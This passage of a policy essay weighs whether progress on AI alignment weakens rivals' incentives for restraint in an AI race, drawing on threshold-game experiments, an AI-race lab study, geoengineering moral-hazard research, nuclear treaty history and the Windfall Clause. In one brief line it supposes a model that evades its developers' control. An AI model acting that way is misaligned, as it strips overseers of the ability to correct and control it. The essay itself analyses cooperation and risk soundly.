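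So people can fail to cooperate even when cooperating would still leave them clearly better off. The smaller gain may not be the only reason, because the higher target also left less room for free-riders. Three of the five players can reach 100 tokens on their own, but reaching 150 takes at least four.

### Where the danger begins and how bad it is

An experimenter can tell players the probability of a loss, but AI companies have no such figure. They disagree about how capable a system can become before it is dangerous, and about how much harm it would then do. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately in an experiment published in PNAS in 2012. Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain about the threshold at which the loss would occur, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference to whether they avoided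 it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much of the second kind groups can tolerate. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned €0.05 for each member of the group, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average. Some groups knew it exactly, and others knew only a range.

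Suppose a group has bought enough chips to be safe wherever in the range the threshold lies. A member who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 lost by not buying it. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the member does better by buying it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, and each member is tempted to let the others pay. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is €15/€0.95, or about 15.8 chips, wide.

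| Threshold | Members' loss from one missing chip | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, and one group with a 7% chance | 18% |

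The groups behaved much as the formula predicts. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to ruin cooperation, although the average threshold hadn't changed and everyone would still have gained if the group had bought 160 chips. Players' promises also lost their value when the incentive to keep them disappeared.

By the same formula, if the loss were €7.50 instead of €15, the dividing line would fall to about 7.9 chips, and a range of 145 to 155 would be too wide. Groups facing that range would still have reason to want an agreement, because each member would end up €1.25 ahead on average if the group bought 155 chips, and €3.50 behind if it bought only the cheap ones. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't run this version, but it is the clearest case in the experimental literature of how a smaller danger could destroy an agreement that would still benefit everyone.

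Alignment research might move rivals towards restraint or away from it. Methods that make a disaster less harmful or less likely lower the dividing line, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Tests that show how capable a model must be before it starts to evade its developers' control would narrow the range, which makes restraint easier. But a small improvement in such tests might achieve nothing. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 didn't help any group avoid the disaster. In an earlier study, Hurlstone and colleagues found that a warning halfway through the game had no effect when it removed 70 per cent of the uncertainty, but more than doubled the chance of success when it removed 90 per cent.

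The result about the size of the loss is more encouraging for rivals who disagree about how bad misalignment would be, because they may not need to settle that question before they agree to stay away from the danger. But the average loss in the 2012 experiment was still large enough to justify the effort, and an optimist about AI denies that this is true of misalignment. All the players in a group also had the same information, so the threshold games don't test what happens when one company is confident that the danger begins with the next model and another is confident that it is five models away. Those companies have a harder problem, because the second sees no harm in building the next model.

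Hurlstone and colleagues tested what happens when the news gets worse. Some groups began with a threshold of between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They immediately contributed much more, but only 7 of 25 groups in the first case and 9 of 25 in the second reached 150. That was hardly better than the 7 of 25 among groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Players' opening pledges predicted their group's eventual contributions poorly, while the pledges they made after the halfway point predicted them well. People apparently acted on their latest view of the danger rather than on their first promises. If the same is true when the news gets better, a voluntary pledge that rivals make while they are frightened won't restrain them for long.

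### The AI-race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game with a winner, unlike the climate games. Its 340 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

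The winner, or both players in a tie, might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. In a comparison planned in advance, the experimenters found no difference between the two higher levels.

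The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how people played. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The difference between this low-risk group and the others is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore at best weak evidence that people race more when racing is safer.

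The rules largely explain why the danger made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under the rules, and one player always chooses Safe. The other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the most dangerous condition, that choice carries a risk of only 10 per cent and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie in which both players always choose Safe. Players therefore have a strong incentive to edge ahead at every level of danger.

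The players jointly lose more from racing when the danger is greater. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each expects about 7 units at a maximum risk of 90 per cent and 27 at 60 per cent, far below the 59 from a safe tie. At 10 per cent each expects 61, so mutual racing is slightly better for both. As in Milinski's game, the low-risk condition gives the players no joint reason to hold back. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a related computer model that also has a middle range of risk where racing prevails although safety would be better for everyone. For a short race with the same speed advantage, this range runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent risk of disaster.

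The effect in the experiment's title is fragile. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some of the analyses, but this was barely significant in one version of the full statistical model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). The experimenters had also not preregistered it as a hypothesis. The rival's last choice was a better predictor. In one of the simpler models, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That looks like a stag hunt, although this link just missed significance in the experimenters' planned analysis.

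Because the danger was private and the players couldn't talk to each other or make a deal, the experiment can't show whether a shared fear would lead the two sides to agree. A slightly changed version could test this by having the winner's setback wipe out both players and allowing them to negotiate before they start.

Researchers could also run such variants with language models, but the models' choices are a poor substitute for data on people, at least until someone has checked that the models understand the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same race and found no common strategy. Some models could state the rules accurately but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the format of their answers could change how they played.

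### Solar geoengineering and the wish to cut emissions

Climate researchers have spent years studying a similar question about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Like alignment research, it could reduce the damage from a dangerous activity without anyone doing less of it, and many people worry that it would weaken the will to cut emissions.

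The experiments have mostly not supported this. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues gave groups in a collective-risk game the option of deploying solar geoengineering, and average spending on emission cuts rose. Cherry (2023) reviewed the two game experiments that existed by then, and neither showed a fall. Researchers have also told members of the public about geoengineering, in one case reaching about 340,000 Facebook users, and have generally found little change in support for climate action.

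One possible reason is that the technology is alarming. People who hear that scientists are thinking of dimming the sun may conclude that the climate problem is worse than they thought. Players in a game may also cut emissions so that nobody feels the need to deploy the technology. Alignment research doesn't obviously have either effect. A paper that reports a more controllable model is good news, and the worry is that people who believe it will be less willing to cooperate.

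*Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) has the most relevant result, because it varied both how much damage geoengineering prevented and how certain its effects were. Having the technology generally increased cooperation on emissions, as before, but players cut emissions significantly less as it became more effective and more certain. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to cut emissions less, while those it could harm cut them more, to reduce its role.

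This fits the theory better than the earlier null results seemed to. A crude and frightening remedy can push people to cooperate, while a reliable one lets them relax, starting with those it helps most. In the AI race, the leader is the one helped most. The parallel with the vulnerable players is looser, but a laggard that fears a rival's well-controlled AI might push harder for restraint as alignment improves.

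Expecting others to slacken can also do harm. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) reports this effect in a game where one player acts as a policymaker and decides whether to use geoengineering. An AI company could make the same mistake if it withheld a safety method because it expected rivals to respond by racing.

### From students to governments and firms

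The sums in these games are tiny. A student in Milinski's experiment could lose €40, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each participant an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. No ethics committee would let an experimenter threaten people with anything like extinction, and people might be far more careful with their lives than with €40. But the gains that tempt AI companies are larger than £2 by a similar margin, and behaviour in these games depends mostly on the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss.

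Even that ratio is hard to apply outside the laboratory. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to choose numbers that match the real climate problem, and they advise caution in applying their results to actual temperature targets. The same caution applies to AI. Cooperation fails in the game when the range is wider than 15.8 chips, but we can't infer from this how many months of disagreement about dangerous capabilities a treaty could survive. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over than their size.

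Governments and companies also act through representatives. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the climate game in which 18 players form six "countries" of three and play three games in a row. The successful strategies are extortionate, meaning that players who use them pay less than a fair share while others make up the difference. A shared danger can then produce enough cooperation to avert disaster and still reward the most stubborn negotiator. In a settlement on AI, this would affect how the parties divide the gains.

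Companies are probably guided more by expected profit than students are. The students who faced a 10 per cent risk gave away almost a third of their money for no expected return, and a firm answerable to shareholders would be less likely to do so. The games may therefore understate how quickly firms would abandon restraint as the danger fell. Firms also have lobbyists and a public to persuade, which experiments on ordinary people would not capture. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a briefing on the climate debate, calls the crowding-out of emission cuts "clearly real" and expects vested interests to use the technology as one more excuse for doing too little. An oil company can argue that the public should feel safer even if it doesn't feel safer itself, and so could an AI company with a promising alignment result.

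## Nuclear agreements made in fear, and which of them lasted

Nuclear weapons put governments in shared danger, and archives now show much of what their leaders privately thought about it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in 1946, settled on two modest measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed in 1972 to stay almost undefended against missiles. One history can't show how often fear leads to agreement. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) count the early nuclear years as a single observation and recommend studying how the people involved reasoned more than the outcome.

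### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that defences had eventually emerged against every earlier weapon, but that against this one "adequate defense does not exist".

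Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium supply, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would be punished swiftly, and the great powers would lose their Security Council veto in atomic matters so that none could shield itself from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how, but only once the controls were working.

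Much of this design concerned the response window, the time a party has to answer a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. The authority would therefore spread its plants around the world so that no country could capture most of them. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, Dean Acheson and James Conant, who helped shape the American policy, saw the scheme mainly as a "warning device".

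Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

Either order left one side exposed halfway through. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to disarm first and trust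 the Soviet Union afterwards. The United States had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, and Vannevar Bush, one of Acheson's advisers, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger military.

Soviet leaders made some concessions. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites, not inspectors based in the country. On 31 December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote amounted to a defeat for the plan because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

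In 1946, many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in the next major war, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this fear explains why governments took such a radical plan seriously. But fear of the bomb did not make most Americans willing to share atomic secrets. In polls taken seven weeks after Hiroshima, some 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned were opposed, according to a US Department of Energy history.

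The people who had to make the deal were less afraid than the public. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and many officials were sure they could stay ahead after that. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and historians see little sign that he feared either the bomb or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. In the terms of the worked example, both sides liked their no-agreement outcome, because the leader expected to keep its lead and the laggard expected to catch up. The two governments therefore had little reason to make concessions, however frightened their citizens were.

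The Soviet Union, which was behind the United States, was right that it could catch up. It tested a bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Fear also led some people towards war. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. According to one listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in a speech for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Katzke and Futerman see the same motive for a preventive strike in a race to superintelligence, except that in the Soviet case people were urging the leader to attack the laggard.

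The failure of the Baruch Plan is a problem for the view that rivals should settle as early as possible. Baruch presented the plan only ten months after Hiroshima, when the memory was fresh and only one country had to disarm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They list other changes that might have, including rough military parity, which would have made an even exchange easier to find, and leaders who worried far more about an arms race. By their account, American officials had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and were negotiating for propaganda. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet side was doing the same and wanted Washington to recapture "moral ascendancy" (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

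### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. This time the leaders themselves were frightened. President John F. Kennedy reportedly estimated that the crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, a figure that Finke (2026) repeats in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

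Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two agreements. The first, in June 1963, set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. A faster link helped both sides equally and required neither to give up any weapons, so there was almost nothing to bargain over. The second was the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

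The Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, although the negotiators had been discussing a complete ban since 1958. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground one can look like an earthquake, and the Americans wanted to send inspectors to check. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the haggling through declassified documents. The United States had once wanted 20 inspections a year but came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev had hinted that he might accept 2 or 3, and would not go higher.

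So the two sides differed by perhaps three visits a year, and even the memory of Cuba did not bring them to agreement. They also disagreed about what the inspectors could do. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was holding back the same cards that Wallace had described in 1946.

Khrushchev changed his mind about a smaller deal after the crisis, probably out of fear. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests, and he refused to consider it until the late spring of 1963. Negotiators then met in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed three weeks later. They could move that fast because they had spent years on the details. Their speed is the best argument in this history for drafting an agreement before a crisis, so that frightened leaders have something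 to sign. The employees of AI companies who asked in July 2026 for work on the tools for a slowdown had a similar idea.

Burr and Montford write that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a treaty, but they also describe several other motives. People around the world had been alarmed about radioactive fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China too, and the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China.

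These other motives explain the treaty's terms better than the Cuban missile crisis does. The treaty ended fallout from the superpowers' tests and made it more expensive for a new country to develop a bomb, but it removed no missiles and would not have prevented a second crisis. The White House Accord of 2026 likewise did not restrict the race itself.

### Why the treaty lasted and the moratorium did not

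The test ban was still in force in 2013, fifty years after it was signed and more than twenty after the Soviet Union ended. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers also technically violated the treaty when their underground tests leaked radioactive debris. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that American officials knew of Soviet "technical violations", but neither government criticised the other in public because of a "gentlemen's agreement".

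The test ban treaty probably lasted because it required so little. The American military chiefs had said in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the country superior, and they accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing. Both sides then made underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. A government that can test underground gains little from testing in the open air, where everyone will notice. The parties therefore had good reasons to keep the treaty after their fear had faded, reasons they would not have had under an agreement that really restricted them.

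An earlier attempt at restraint did hold the three powers back, but it failed. In 1958 they stopped all testing under an informal moratorium while they negotiated. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a treaty, and their leaders were due to meet in Paris to settle the number of inspections and the length of a pause on small underground tests. On 1 May, two weeks before the summit, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons over the next year and a half.

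The moratorium on nuclear testing failed in 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, when the rivals were becoming more afraid of each other. The argument about alignment would instead predict that restraint fails when people relax. But a crisis can increase both the fear of a disaster that would ruin everyone, which gives rivals a reason to hold back together, and the fear of the rival, which gives each a reason to arm. Fear of the rival was stronger in 1961, though the shared fear seems to have been stronger after the Cuban missile crisis. The American government's refusal to pause AI while China continues suggests that fear of the rival could outweigh the shared fear again.

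### Missile defence and deliberate vulnerability

Baruch had argued that nations had to cooperate because no defence against the bomb existed. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred both from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Each could protect two small areas with up to 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one area. Finke counts the treaty among the closer precedents for an AI agreement because both sides gave up a possible military advantage and accepted limits on future technology as well as existing systems.

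Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why they banned missile shields. Suppose each side feels safe if 100 of its warheads would reach the enemy even after a surprise attack, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of its arsenal. Each side would then need 500 warheads. If its enemy builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads, it needs 5,000, and any agreed limit on warheads is unlikely to last.

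A shield would also make a crisis more dangerous. If the side with 500 warheads fired all of them, 50 would get through the shield. If the shield's owner struck first, the other side would have only 100 warheads left to fire back, and 10 would get through. Because the shield protects its owner best after a first strike, the other side has to worry about an attack even if the owner only wants to be safe.

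Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the general argument against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in 1967. Kosygin was unconvinced and saw nothing wrong with a country defending itself. Five years later his government signed the treaty limiting such defences. By then each country could destroy the other even if it was attacked first, so neither had to give up a commanding lead, as the United States would have had to in 1946. Missile defences were also easier to give up because they were expensive and did not work well.

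The Cold War doesn't show that waiting for parity is better than trying for an early settlement, because the superpowers reached parity only by getting through the Cuban crisis without a war. If Kennedy's estimate of a one in three chance of war was anywhere near right, waiting was a terrible risk, and they were lucky to survive it.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would one day make nuclear missiles useless. Critics called it "Star Wars", because many of the proposed defences would orbit in space. The ABM Treaty banned tests of space-based defences, though Reagan's officials argued for a looser reading of it.

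On 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range weapons, and by the second afternoon they were discussing whether to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev's one condition was that the United States confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused to accept that limit on a defence that did not exist yet, even in exchange for eliminating the weapons it was meant to stop, and they went home without signing anything.

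Admirers of SDI draw the opposite lesson from the same events. They believe Gorbachev offered such deep cuts only because he feared an American shield that his country could not afford to match. Some evidence supports this. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks at the end of 1983, and the new talks they joined in 1985 covered space weapons, which they badly wanted to stop. The prospect of a shield may well have brought them back.

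It is less clear that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) produced the agreements that followed. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing those missiles. By then Soviet scientists, including the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, were arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat a shield in space. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and his own reasons for wanting better relations. SDI seems to have made the Soviet Union, as the laggard, offer more, while making the United States, as the leader, less willing to accept. In the worked example, too, a safer race made the leader demand more.

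The ABM Treaty remained in force through SDI and for ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. It had no end date, but Article XV allowed either side to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Finke quotes his explanation that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush also pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

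The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the episode that best fits the worry that progress on alignment will weaken the incentive to cooperate. Fear of a war between the superpowers had faded, and the United States, by then far stronger than Russia, left the treaty. It isn't a clean test, because a new fear had arisen as well. Bush gave notice three months after the attacks of 11 September, and he wanted a defence against a handful of missiles, not against Russia's whole arsenal.

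Restraint also took years to weaken, and other quarrels contributed. The United States and Russia signed a new treaty on warhead numbers three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect. Russia did declare itself no longer bound by START II, but that arms treaty had never come into force. The two countries agreed to further limits in 2010, which have since expired. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian missiles as an answer to the American withdrawal.

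Of the three episodes, missile defence most clearly supports early agreement. In 1972 neither government had a missile defence system worth keeping. By 1986 Reagan had staked his reputation on building one, and companies and laboratories had contracts to work on it. Rivals who want to limit what the leader in AI does with a well-aligned system would probably find it easier to agree before anyone has one.

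### One-sided and shared protection

A missile shield is a poor model for alignment in one important respect, because it protects only its owner and makes the other side less safe by weakening that side's ability to retaliate. An American president in 1986 had no obvious reason to want Moscow to have a shield, but the leader in an AI race has a strong reason to want the laggard's system to be under control.

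Alignment methods are also easier to share. Reagan repeatedly offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously when the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. His doubt was reasonable, because Reagan was promising to hand over hardware that nobody had built yet, and a later president could have broken the promise. A laboratory can publish an alignment method today, and a rival can test it on its own models without taking the laboratory's word for it.

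Nuclear history has a closer parallel in the locks that American engineers developed around 1960 to stop anyone from firing a weapon without a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, a Pentagon official described such safeguards in a public speech, partly hoping that Soviet planners would adopt something similar. Neither side needed to keep the idea secret to deter the other.

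Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons does not end the race between the people who own the weapons. It can even tempt whoever is behind to cut corners, as in the extended version of *Racing to the Precipice*. Some methods for making an AI model do what its developers want also make it more useful, so a leader that published them might give away part of its lead.

The comparison with a shield is also partly right. If a laggard fears domination more than an accident, sharing alignment methods does not remove the threat unless the laggard can catch up. Parity eventually eased this problem for the superpowers. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and AI has no obvious similar plateau. Two AI rivals might therefore never reach the position Washington and Moscow were in when they signed their 1972 arms control agreements.

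A leader could offer its alignment methods in return for a limit on speed, which would give the laggard something useful at once. But the leader cannot take the methods back if the laggard cheats, so it would want inspectors in place before it handed anything over. The laggard would want the methods before it let the inspectors in, and the two would repeat Baruch and Gromyko's argument about who goes first.

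## The Windfall Clause and promises made before anyone has won

When Baruch and Gromyko argued over who should go first, the United States already had the bomb. Rivals may find it easier to agree on how to share the winnings when they don't yet know which of them will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a contract for AI companies. A company that signs it promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. The proposal was mainly meant to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, but a promise to share can also give rivals less reason to race.

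The illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of annual profit:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 per cent rate.

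### Why sign early

The pledge costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million. If the company had an even chance of the windfall and only five years to wait, the expected cost would be more than $1.5 trillion.

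American company law also favours signing early. Directors must act in the company's interest, and courts judge a donation by what it was expected to cost when the board approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5 billion, but they were a reasonable payment when the company granted them. A board that waits until it expects to win may therefore find it harder to justify the pledge to its shareholders.

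A guaranteed share also insures a party against losing, as in the version of the worked example with square-root satisfaction. The same version can separate this motive from the fear of catastrophe. Suppose a deal divides the future but does nothing to make the race safer. The misalignment risk then lowers the value of signing and of not signing in the same proportion, so it has no effect on the bargaining range. Only the odds of winning matter:

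| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the laggard concedes | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Two rivals with equal chances of winning would both be glad to split the future equally. Once one rival has more than a 71 per cent chance, it prefers to gamble on winning.

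Alignment progress therefore weakens the motive for restraint, while growing certainty about the winner weakens the motive for dividing the gains, and either motive can disappear first. A leader that is sure to win a race with a 0.5 risk of catastrophe still has good reason to slow down, but it no longer needs insurance against losing. Two evenly matched rivals with perfectly aligned AI have only the insurance motive left. A laggard that wants a share should ask for it before a leader emerges or, failing that, while the race is still dangerous enough for the leader to need its cooperation.

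O'Keefe and colleagues recommend holding the discussion while economic circumstances are "calm", before some parties are much richer and others resentful. That timing seems right for an agreement on how to divide the gains. Fear may help rivals agree on restraint, but it does little to help them reach a sharing deal if everyone already knows who will win.

The insurance motive is probably weaker for companies than for governments or individuals. An investor can buy shares in every serious contender and not care which one wins. Companies have other reasons to sign, such as attracting employees who want to work somewhere responsible and making punitive taxes or nationalisation less likely. These benefits start when they sign, long before they have to pay anything.

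### How sharing changes the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova and two colleagues, adds the pledge to the *Racing to the Precipice* model. Under the pledge, the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. "Donation enmity" measures how much worse a donation is for a team than keeping the money, from 0 (just as good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no team has to donate if a rival would have kept the whole prize.

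Because the winner keeps less and the loser likes some of what the donations pay for, the pledge in effect multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × donation enmity). Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a donation enmity of 0.4. If they pledge 62.5 per cent of the prize (τ = 0.625), their effective enmity falls to 0.5. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2, the disaster risk then falls from 0.33 to 0.19 if each team knows only its own capability, and from 0.42 to 0.23 if capabilities are public. In the public case, each team's expected payoff before the race rises from 0.29 to 0.43, even after subtracting what it loses by donating.

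Teams that pledge the whole prize have nothing left to race for and take every precaution. Whether they would sign such a pledge depends on how much they like the good causes and how dangerous the race is. At µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, they sign if donation enmity is no higher than about 0.42. At µ = 10, where the race carries only a 5 per cent risk, the limit falls to 0.29. A safer race therefore makes teams choosier about where the money goes. The limit never falls below 0.25, however safe the race becomes, because a team that doesn't know who will win must also consider that a rival may win the whole prize.

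A leader that already knows it is ahead makes a different calculation. The values in the table come from the model's formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. Each pledge listed removes the risk entirely.

| Leader's advantage | Disaster risk without a pledge | Pledge the leader likes best | Leader's payoff without a pledge | Leader's payoff with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
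| 0.1 | 0.80 | 87% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 53% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A leader with a small advantage will give away most of the prize to stop a close rival from skipping safety precautions. With an advantage of 0.5, it can take every precaution and still win, so it has no reason to share.

Alignment progress can remove the leader's motive to make a pledge even if its advantage stays the same. The danger factor *d* from the earlier extension of the model multiplies every chance of disaster. With *d* = 0.5 in the second row, the laggard is so tempted to cut corners that only a pledge of about 80 per cent would prevent it, and the leader's payoff would rise only from 0.65 to 0.68. Below about *d* = 0.46, the leader does better without any pledge. The laggard would still take no precautions if it had to, and the race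 would still carry a risk of about a third, but the leader would rather accept that risk than give away most of the prize.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that companies would rarely want to leave an early agreement after learning who was ahead, but this is doubtful for the strongest pledges. In its main example, with two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead in 56 per cent of races, and in all of those it would be better off without a pledge. If the teams had pledged the whole prize and donation enmity was 0.4, the leader would regret signing in 72 per cent of races. The paper acknowledges that a leader would want to weaken a strong early pledge. Smaller pledges are less likely to be regretted in this way.

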